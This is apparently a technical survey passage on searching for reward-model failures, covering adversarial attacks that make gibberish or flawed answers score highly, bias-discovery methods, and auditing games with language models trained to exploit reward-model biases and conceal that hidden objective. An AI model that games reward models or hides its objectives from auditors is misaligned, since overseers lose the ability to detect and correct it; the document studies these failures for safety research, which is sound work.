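Retraining on Adv-RM's attacks helped, but code gaming remained far above its starting level. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both reward models learned from the same training data. This is plausible, since two models trained on the same raters' judgements would both tend to score agreement highly. But changing the source of the attacks improved the results by only 4 to 5 points, and most of the remaining gain came from using the Auditor during training. The comparison also measures how policies behaved after training, which is only indirect evidence of what each search found.

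### Searching outside natural language

Adv-RM starts from an ordinary chat model, so most of what it tries is readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for failures on unreadable text instead. In their method, TOMPA, a language model writes an answer, and a fixed scrambling step replaces its tokens with others so that the reward model receives nonsense. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more common. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

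TOMPA also needs no second reward model. Adv-RM uses one to avoid good answers, but scrambled text contains hardly any. TOMPA gets round the problem of judging unusual cases by searching text that is almost always clearly bad.

The main target, a Skywork reward model built on Llama, ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a version built on Qwen. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight attack outputs with a reference answer from GPT-5. They scrambled either by reading the token numbers with another model's vocabulary or by shuffling the vocabulary at random. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of outputs that scored above the reference answer.

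| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random token strings | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Optimised, other vocabulary | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

Scrambling alone does not explain the high scores. Before any optimisation, outputs from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of them scored higher than the reference answers.

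A developer who tested the Llama-based model on random strings would have found no failures. All 800 strings correctly scored below the reference answers, yet the same model gave an average score of 43.78 to similar nonsense produced by the attack. The comparison somewhat favours the attack, which scored 512 outputs in every training step and so tested many more outputs overall. But a larger random sample would probably not have helped. The scores of the eight random strings for a prompt typically spanned less than 2 points, while the reference answers scored about 21 points higher. If the random scores followed a normal distribution, that gap would be more than 30 standard deviations.

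Random testing measures how a reward model treats typical nonsense, and it can miss extreme cases that optimisation finds easily.

Length also mattered for at least one form of the attack. When Zhang and colleagues cut the optimised outputs short, the average score stayed below that of the reference answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 by 2,048 tokens. A search restricted to shorter texts could therefore have missed this failure, as could a reviewer who checked the score over only the first three-quarters of the text.

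### Steering one token at a time

Training an attack policy is expensive, and a search can also use the score while a fixed policy is writing. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, built such a search, called REFORM. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write answers people would reject. At each step this policy, $\pi^-$, proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that maximises

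$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \ln \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the answer up to and including the new token, and the second favours tokens that keep the text fluent. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. To find the opposite errors, a normally trained policy proposes the tokens and the search favours low scores.

If the policy reliably writes bad answers, any high score is an error, so there is less need for a judge to check the answers. Nobody has to guess in advance which features the reward model overvalues, either. However, the method relies on scores for unfinished answers, and Nikulkov's experiments in the first section showed that standard reward models are bad at scoring those. Pathmanathan and Huang accept that this is imperfect in theory, but cite earlier work in which it was good enough in practice.

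REFORM was tested on two datasets about harmful requests, and language models checked whether each altered answer still belonged to its intended class. In one published example, the question was about attacking a bank's computer systems, and the search produced a refusal with garbled spelling and capitals. The reward model scored this refusal at −1.21 and an answer that explained how to carry out such an attack at 2.08.

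REFORM was clearly better than random changes and prompts based on a list of known features at finding good answers with low scores. At finding bad answers with high scores, which are the boundary failures, it did only about as well as those simpler methods. Pathmanathan and Huang say they limited the choice to five tokens to keep the text readable. With ten or more, the search found more failures but produced less readable text. Requiring readable text therefore excludes some failures, while a search without that requirement, like TOMPA, may find cases that no policy would ever write.

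They then added corrected pairs to the training data, about 4,300 on top of 42,500 for one dataset, and trained a new reward model. On average it performed better on padded, repetitive and misspelled answers, but slightly worse on answers with unusual capitalisation. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. They present the method as a way to find and repair some failures, and say that finding all of them this way could be intractable.

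### What a failed search shows

The style-rewriting attack mentioned above made 6,400 attempts, 50 on each of 128 prompts, and none succeeded. Yet Adv-RM could fool the same kind of reward model on every test prompt. A developer who ran only the style-rewriting attack would have missed these failures.

The same doubt applies to a reward model on which Adv-RM has stopped working. Retraining may have removed the failures that the attack could reach. But the attack may also have got stuck during training, or the second reward model may like the same bad answers as the first. To tell these apart, a developer could run the attack again with a different second model, a different penalty weight or a different starting policy. If all of those failed too, it would be better evidence, though still only about the region that such attacks explore. (A later section takes up what can be proved about the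 rest.)

If an attack finds no failures within that region, an ordinary training run that explores the same kind of text is unlikely to find any either, because the attack aims directly at failures and so pushes harder towards them. Beigi and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they stop updating their Auditor, a classifier, before ordinary training begins. They expect that a classifier trained against a policy optimised to evade it will also withstand ordinary training, which doesn't aim at evasion.

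The reasoning fails when training reaches outputs that the attack did not search. Policies trained with reward models that had been retrained on Adv-RM's attacks still became sycophantic, because a policy can do so without writing anything that two reward models would score differently.

### Whether gibberish would arise in training

A developer may reply that the failures TOMPA finds don't matter, because no policy in normal training would write such text. Unlike ordinary training, TOMPA scrambles the policy's output and switches off the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Christian and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own work, since it is unclear how a reward model's oddities interact with that penalty. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that training won't lead a policy to write strange text if the starting policy doesn't write any.

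Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put a number on how strongly the penalty resists. They optimised strings of 133 tokens for a high score on a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The natural logarithm of the best string's probability under an ordinary chat model was about −1,340. For a policy that behaved normally 99% of the time and produced this string the other 1%, the distance from the starting policy would be

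$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and the average score would rise by only about 0.026. By the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling given earlier, the same distance would allow a developer to choose the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers, which would raise the score far more. With the penalised objective from the first section, the string would be worth using only if the penalty weight $\beta$ were below about 0.002.

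This is good evidence that the penalty would keep a policy away from that string, but weaker evidence about gibberish in general, because many different nonsense strings may score high and their probabilities add up. A larger score advantage would also justify a larger distance. TOMPA's texts beat good reference answers by 16 to 26 points on the Llama-based model, though scores from different reward models are not comparable.

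Kwa and colleagues also proved that the penalty can fail completely if the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose that chance is $1/t^2$, and a new policy raises it to $10/t$. Scores above $t$ then contribute at least 10 points to the average, however large $t$ is. The new policy's distance from the starting policy is less than 0.1 nats when $t$ is 1,000 and less than 0.001 nats when $t$ is a million. A policy could therefore get a high average score with almost no penalty, without its answers getting any better.

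Their measurements suggest that current reward models are mostly safe from this. They found no sign of a heavy tail in Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model. A test with 30,000 random strings was ambiguous. But these samples, like the random strings in the TOMPA experiment, show how scores are distributed in the text sampled, and the proof concerns scores too rare to appear there.

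The reply also applies only when the text being scored comes from a policy in training. As Pathmanathan and Huang point out, developers also use reward models to rank and filter text from other sources. The penalty has no effect on that text. Anyone who can submit text and see its score can run a search like TOMPA.

The developer is probably right about gibberish in ordinary training with a reasonable penalty. But that reply doesn't cover failures in plausible language, which are much closer to what the policy already writes. When Beigi and colleagues added the penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning, sycophancy in the Llama-3.1-8B policy fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, still well above its starting rate of 34.1%. The policy's helpfulness score also fell by 9 points.

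## Searching for patterns of error in outputs and internals

Attacks such as Adv-RM and TOMPA return individual answers that score too high. Suppose one such answer, about a video game, includes an invented quotation from the game's publisher. A developer can add it to the training data as a bad example, but it is only one input. A description of the error, such as "answers with invented quotations score too high", also covers answers to prompts that nobody has tried.

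A developer can also test a description by writing new answers with and without invented quotations and comparing their scores. If the scores support the description, the same answers can serve as training pairs, and a person can judge whether a policy is likely to learn to invent quotations.

A description of a reward model's bias can still be too broad or too narrow. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that favoured triple spacing. It favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of 512 prompts. On 64 requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists, so "prefers lists" is accurate for those requests but too broad as a general claim.

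### Proposing and testing a bias

Wang and colleagues start their search with 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. A language model writes many user prompts on each topic. Six other language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

Wang and colleagues then show several scored answers to the same prompt to the language model that proposes features, which they call attributes. They reverse the scores first and ask which attributes are common among the answers that now appear low-scoring, so that the model looks for faults in answers that originally scored high. They don't tell it that they are looking for reward-model biases, because it might then just list biases described in its training data.

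An attribute that is common among high-scoring answers may have nothing to do with their scores. Answers with quotations might also be longer, for example. To isolate the attribute, a language model rewrites each answer to include it while changing as little else as possible. This gives pairs of answers, $y_{A=1}$ with the attribute $A$ and $y_{A=0}$ without it. The effect on the reward model is the average difference in score:

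$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also compares the two answers in each pair. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer with the attribute, counting a tie as half. Wang and colleagues call $A$ a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. Suppose adding an invented quotation to three answers raises their scores by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, and the judge prefers the original every time. Then $R(A)$ is 0.5 and $J(A)$ is 0, so the attribute counts as a bias.

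The search discards some of the weakest attributes and favours those that have a large effect on the reward model but a low score from the judge. A language model writes four variations on each remaining attribute, and the search tests them in the next round. Each topic starts with 64 attributes, and the search tests 320 over five rounds.

Up to ten attributes per topic then go through a stricter check on new prompts. This check uses rewriting models from three different companies, in case one of them changes more than the attribute. After this check and a manual review, 17 candidates remained, from only 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of them passed the final test, which required an effect with at least two of the three rewriting models.

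The candidates include ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a web search, and responding to requests for help with unethical behaviour by describing the mistakes that usually get people caught.

On questions about made-up events, the search generated the attribute of quoting a named official or agency without a source. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was one case of a broader problem, so they wrote their own attribute, "specific hallucinated details and subtly false information". Adding it to answers raised their scores by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answers only 15.6% of the time. The search had found a real problem, but its attribute was too narrow, and a developer who corrected only the quotations might have left most of the problem in place.

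### How the search reached triple spacing

The triple-spacing bias came from a line of attributes that began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on score | Judge prefers altered answer |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
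| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly gave lower scores to responses with the first two attributes. The search kept these attributes because each round discards only some of those with negative effects. If it had discarded them all, this line of search would have ended before reaching the change in spacing.

None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, and four more of the 17 candidate attributes were also absent from them, so writing variations can lead the search to attributes that the samples lack. Wang and colleagues also compared their five-round search with a three-round search and a single large batch, each testing 320 attributes. The five-round search did best and the single batch did worst. This is weak evidence, because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any attributes that passed the checks.

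The search found triple spacing only on political questions. When Wang and colleagues tested it on the other topics, it also raised scores on most of those that called for conversational answers in plain text. The searches on those topics had therefore missed the bias, unless the removal of duplicates hid some earlier finds. The search on political questions needed a stray typing error to start it off.

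### Recall for planted biases

To measure recall, Wang and colleagues planted three preferences: for answers that open with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", for answers with section headings, and for answers with lists. Simple text-matching rules can detect all three. They gave one ordinary reward model both roles in the search, so that the reward model and the judge would differ only on the planted attribute and some random noise. With $A(y) = 1$ for an answer that has the attribute and 0 otherwise, the two scores are

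$$r(x,y) + b\,A(y) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad r(x,y) - b\,A(y) + \varepsilon_2$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the planted preference, and the noise terms represent everything else that might affect a score. Wang and colleagues ran only the proposal step, ten times for each condition, and counted how often the planted attribute was among the proposals. The test therefore does not measure how often later rounds would recover an attribute that the proposer missed.

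Wang and colleagues first varied the noise for the filler preference. The proposer often named the attribute even when the noise nearly hid its effect on the scores. They conclude that the proposer doesn't only propose attributes that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. This makes the search robust to noise, but also suggests that the proposer relies partly on general knowledge of how answers vary. Fillers, headings and lists are among the first features anyone would think of, so a planted preference for an unfamiliar feature would have been a harder test.

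They then varied how many of the sampled answers had the attribute. Detection was best when many answers had it and many did not, and it fell when the attribute was nearly absent or nearly universal. A simple calculation shows why. If a share $q$ of answers has the attribute, the chance that two random answers differ in it is

$$2q(1-q)$$

| Share of answers with the attribute | Chance that two answers differ in it |
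|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 2% |

A proposer that compares answers has little information to use at either end. The exact detection rates are very uncertain, since five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

Most edge cases are triggered by strange features that ordinary policies rarely produce. Others could involve features that nearly all the sampled answers share. If all six answering models write polished prose, for example, the proposer can't discover that the reward model overvalues polish. Wang and colleagues think their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, though they accept that it hasn't found every bias. That seems fair for familiar attributes that vary among the sampled answers, but it doesn't extend to edge cases.

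Changing the proposer's samples would probably help. A policy trained hard against the reward model, or an attack such as Adv-RM, produces many answers with features that are rare in ordinary policies' answers. If the proposer were given only those answers, however, nearly all of them might share the features, which would then be just as hard to detect. An even mixture of ordinary and optimised answers would provide the most contrast.

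### Rewriting a reward model as a rubric

A developer can try to describe everything a reward model prefers, rather than look for one bias at a time. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI method for this called ARGO. It trains a language model to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria in plain English. A second language model uses the rubric to compare pairs of answers, and training favours rubrics that make the second model's preferences match the reward model's.

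The measure of mismatch uses probabilities. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability $p$ of being better and the judge with the rubric gives it $q$, the penalty for that pair is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

When $p$ is 0.9, the penalty is 0 if $q$ is also 0.9, about 0.37 if $q$ is 0.5 and about 1.76 if $q$ is 0.1. After each round, the method reviews earlier attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's instructions.

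Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of general users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the general users' model favored concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, acceptance of the user's premise, and a confident tone. The rubric for the experts' model put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken, and the rubric correctly reflected this by giving function a low priority.

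On unseen pairs, the judge with a rubric agreed with about 76% of the preferences of the general users' reward model, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the remaining 24% are probably close calls. In other cases, the judge may have misapplied a sound rubric, or the reward model may have preferences that the rubric doesn't mention. Agreement also measures the rubric as a whole, so an individual line can be wrong without lowering the figure much.

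Even a rubric with much higher agreement could leave out the edge cases. A preference that affects one pair in 1,000 can change agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training gives the rubric writer almost no reason to include it. During training on the experts' reward model, early rubrics had special rules for unusual cases, such as a cap on the score of any answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics agreed with the reward model more often but dropped most of these rules, which are the kind of detail that someone looking for edge cases would want.

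*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each explanation separately. A language model reads two answers and names behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. A rewriting step then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes both tests if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. The researchers train the model to prefer explanations that pass. After training, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half still failed at least one test, so developers need to check even a convincing explanation before acting on it.

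It can also be unclear which inputs a plain-English description covers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write each suspected shortcut as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers can then run the program on a whole dataset, test whether its output predicts the label, and edit the pattern out of some examples to see whether a classifier's prediction changes. The edits are needed because a classifier may not use a pattern found in the data. Two classifiers trained on the same sentence pairs relied on different patterns, and for sentiment classification the method found no shortcuts that the model used.

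Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pattern-finding stages on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Their statistical filter discards any rule that applies to too few examples and can also discard rules that apply to too many. The filter is sensible because rare patterns give unreliable statistics, but it creates much the same blind spot that Wang and colleagues measured.

### Features inside the network

A reward model may represent a feature internally even if nobody has thought to look for it in the answers. Researchers try to find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few parts from a large collection. If $h$ is the internal state, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, then

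$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e$$

The last term, $e$, is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps this error small while penalising the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a quotation or an apology.

The usual reward model makes this especially convenient, because its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the internal state. If that layer has weights $w$ and a constant $c$, and the autoencoder works on the state that feeds directly into it, then

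$$r = c + \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top e$$

The product $w^\top d_i$ is the amount the score rises for each unit of feature $i$'s activity. A feature with a product of 0.3 and an activity of 2 adds 0.6 to the score. The library *reward-lens* (2026) calculates this product for every feature without running the reward model again, so a researcher can rank thousands of features in moments.

Most features near the top of that ranking should raise the score, since a good reward model ought to reward correct reasoning. Someone still has to identify what each feature represents and judge whether the reward model is wrong to favour it. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features that raised the reward, but their first experiments were "not as fruitful" as their search over outputs. They published no figures from these experiments and think the approach deserves more study, so the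 result is only weak evidence against the approach.

Rare features are even harder to find. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on about 16 million tokens of dialogue. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about 16 times, so learning a separate feature for it would do little to reduce the autoencoder's training loss. The pattern's influence on the reward score might then be hidden in the error term or spread over features that mostly represent other things.

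Internal methods have a clearer use when someone has already identified the bias. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that differ in format, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores new answers. Fein and colleagues likewise needed padded and ordinary answers to find and remove the direction for length. A developer could do the same for triple spacing, but only after another search had found that bias.

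### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all the teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

The teams searched for planted beliefs and habits in a language model, not errors in a reward model, but the game is still useful here because the researchers had a complete list of what there was to find.

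In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents about the 52 biases, which included supposed preferences for answers that recommend films and for needless decimal places. They then trained it on pairs of its own answers to favour the ones that exploited more biases. The model also learned to exploit five biases that they had left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had picked up a general aim and not just a list of habits.

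A final stage trained the model to hide its objective. Before that stage, an automated questioner could often get the model to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards it almost never could, even with access to the hidden information. Having the model continue the conversation as the user also failed, as did having it complete a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original model, these two methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. The replication used nearly the same planted biases, so recall can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model.

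Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder that another group had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that responded to the invented documents and to the model exploiting several different biases, including film recommendations and needless decimals. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text such as chemistry terms, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. The researchers knew which behaviour to look for, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that did not.

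Kocher and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the model it came from. For each possible next token $v$ after a piece of text $x$, they subtracted the original model's raw score from the fine-tuned model's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

They calculated this at many positions in ordinary text and counted which tokens rose the most. For example, a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in unrelated text. On the model with 52 planted reward-model biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them, without being told what to look for. This somewhat overstates recall, because a related token is only a clue to a bias, not a description of it. The choice of text also matters, since text in several languages revealed habits that depended on the user's language.

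This would be difficult to apply directly to a reward model, because a reward model gives one score to a whole answer instead of predicting the next token. A developer could compare the scores of two versions of a reward model, but would need answers on which those scores differed.

### Newer audits with planted flaws

The highest recall comes from an audit of much simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models that predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 facts about a patient. They made 24 flawed models by adding one error to each, and mixed them with 8 unaltered ones. Some of the flawed models underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump at some age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

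The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It was told to explain each model and list any problems, but not that flaws had been planted. It audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). All three failures were on the same model, so repeating the audit didn't help. A program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

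The planted errors were large and common. They would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%, and the underestimated groups contained 6% to 13% of patients. The auditor could also try any combination of 25 inputs, whereas a reward model takes text of almost any length as input. Recall would therefore probably be much lower for edge cases in a reward model.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. When Liu and Yang looked again, they found that most of the failed reports described real but small jumps in the predictions. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A planted-flaw test can measure recall for the planted flaws, but it measures false alarms less well, because a report that matches no planted flaw may describe a natural one.

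Recall also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Models that learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts. It is unclear which of these results would be the better guide to natural errors in a reward model, since nobody plants those.

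Some tests also show the auditor examples of the failure at the start. In a medical test from *How to train your model organism* (2026), the auditing agent is given ten examples. Three show the bias, two repeat a case with the patient's demographic details changed, and five are ordinary questions. This tests whether the agent can recognise and describe a pattern, but not whether it can find one. In a search for a rare failure, ten random examples would almost certainly all look normal.

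### False alarms from repeated audits

An audit by a language model can give a different result each time. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) show why it is risky to deal with this by running the audit repeatedly and investigating anything that any run reports. They trained language models to have a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The models revealed the preference when someone asked about animals or soft drinks and otherwise behaved normally.

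Two auditing agents then questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The AuditBench investigator identified them in 13% and 17%, respectively. But in roughly 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted, and in about 60% of those sessions this was its only conclusion.

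The table shows what would happen if a developer accepted any conclusion that appeared at least once. It assumes that sessions are independent and uses Petri's rate for owls.

| Sessions | At least one finds the owl preference | At least one reports the nuclear-energy bias |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 76% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

More sessions raise recall, but they also make the false conclusion almost certain to appear. Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions reach the same conclusion, which is a better rule but here barely separates true conclusions from the false one. With 30 sessions, a measured rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%, which includes 25%. The AuditBench investigator found both real preferences less than 25% of the time.

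Talaei and colleagues mainly propose making the hidden preference easier to detect before the audit. Fine-tuning slightly changes a model's word probabilities even on unrelated prompts, so they attach a small trainable component to the original model and train it to imitate the suspected model on 5,000 such prompts. The component is too small to copy every difference, so it mainly learns the strongest consistent one, which in these tests was the hidden preference. Petri then found the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 100%, well above the rate of the false conclusion. With a full-sized copy, the rates were only 17% and 47%, apparently because the copy also learned to conceal the preference.

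This needs access to the original model and to both models' probabilities. It also depends on the bias being a strong, consistent shift. Talaei and colleagues expect it to work less well for biases that combine many small changes, and they acknowledge that it would miss a sufficiently weak bias.

Petri's instructions may have encouraged the false alarms, because they stated that the model had a hidden preference and asked the agent to name it. An agent that had found nothing therefore had a reason to report the best pattern it had. The nuclear-energy conclusion appeared for both the owl model and the Fanta model, which suggests that it came from the auditor or from a tendency of the original model. Auditing the original model in the same way would help identify such conclusions. Reward models usually have no error-free original to compare against, so each reported bias needs a direct test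 on new pairs of answers, like the final test that removed 7 of the 17 candidates in the search by Wang and colleagues.

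## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to sample

A developer who tests 10,000 answers and finds no failure has still learned something about how common failures are. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being a failure, the chance that all $n$ answers pass is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

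If a developer checks 10,000 randomly sampled answers and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need to check three billion answers and find no failures, using a judge that misses none.

Larger samples turn up failures that small ones miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

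Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem for language models. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, they ask how to estimate the probability of that property when it is too small to measure by random sampling. (Other researchers had asked the same about image classifiers in 2019.)

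### Importance sampling

One solution is to sample from a different distribution in which failures are common, then correct for the change. Let $p(y)$ be the ordinary probability of an output $y$ and $q(y)$ its probability under the altered distribution, called the proposal. Let $h(y)$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With $n$ samples from $q$, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

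Suppose a policy writes a certain bad answer once in a million samples, and an altered copy of the policy writes it once in ten. Each appearance in the copy's samples counts as $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$ of a failure. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the bad answer appears about 100 times, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5}/1{,}000$, or one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million samples to be as precise.

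The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original can, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose the policy also has a second bad answer, which it writes four times in a million, and the altered copy writes this one only once in ten million. The true failure rate is then five in a million. In about 9,999 of every 10,000 runs, the second answer never appears and the estimate is about one in a million, which is too low by a factor of five. Nothing in the samples from those runs reveals the error. In the remaining run, the second answer appears with a weight of 40 and the estimate jumps to 4%, which brings the average over all runs to the correct value.

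Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by adding a direction to the model's internal state that makes harmful answers more likely. They can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the importance weights from varying too much. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and overall they matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They need some harmful answers to tune the proposal, so the method is harder to use for a failure that nobody has seen.

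### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score $s$ that rises on the way to the failure, which happens when $s$ reaches a final level $L_K$. Starting from $L_0 = -\infty$, the probability is a product:

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The method starts with a population of random points and sets the first level so that a fixed share of them passes. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until the population is back to full size. It makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level. Then it sets a higher level and repeats. If 40% pass each time, 23 levels reach a probability of $0.4^{23}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With 2,000 independent points at each level, the standard error would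 be about 13% of the estimate.

Small random changes are hard to make in text, because swapping one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead make the changes to the network's last internal state. They first fit a probability distribution to the states that ordinary inputs produce, then explore that distribution. Any mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real one biases the estimate, and some of the extreme states may not correspond to any possible text.

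For a reward model, $s$ could be the gap between two scorers, as in Adv-RM. Like Adv-RM, splitting would then miss errors that both scorers share. Splitting, like any search that follows a score, also does not help when a failure has no near misses.

### Extrapolating from ordinary internal states

Importance sampling has to produce failures, so it works poorly whenever a search for them would. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the rate from ordinary inputs alone. Their main method splits each internal state into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from another, so $n$ inputs give $n^2$ artificial states.

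Suppose a failure requires two unrelated conditions, each of which holds for one input in 30,000. The failure rate is then about one in 900 million. In a sample of 65,536 inputs, each condition would hold about twice, and almost certainly never for the same input. Pairing each input's result on the first condition with each input's result on the second gives 4.3 billion combinations. Four or five of these would satisfy both conditions, so the estimated failure rate is close to the true rate. The estimate will be too low if the conditions tend to occur together, and too high if one prevents the other.

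Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a number designed to be impossible to trace back to that input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. In principle, then, a developer could estimate the rate of a failure without being able to find a single case.

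### Testing the estimates

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The rare event was the model assigning a particular token the highest probability of coming next. To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution and picked 256 tokens with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

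They scored an estimate $\hat\mu$ of a true rate $\mu$ by

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1$$

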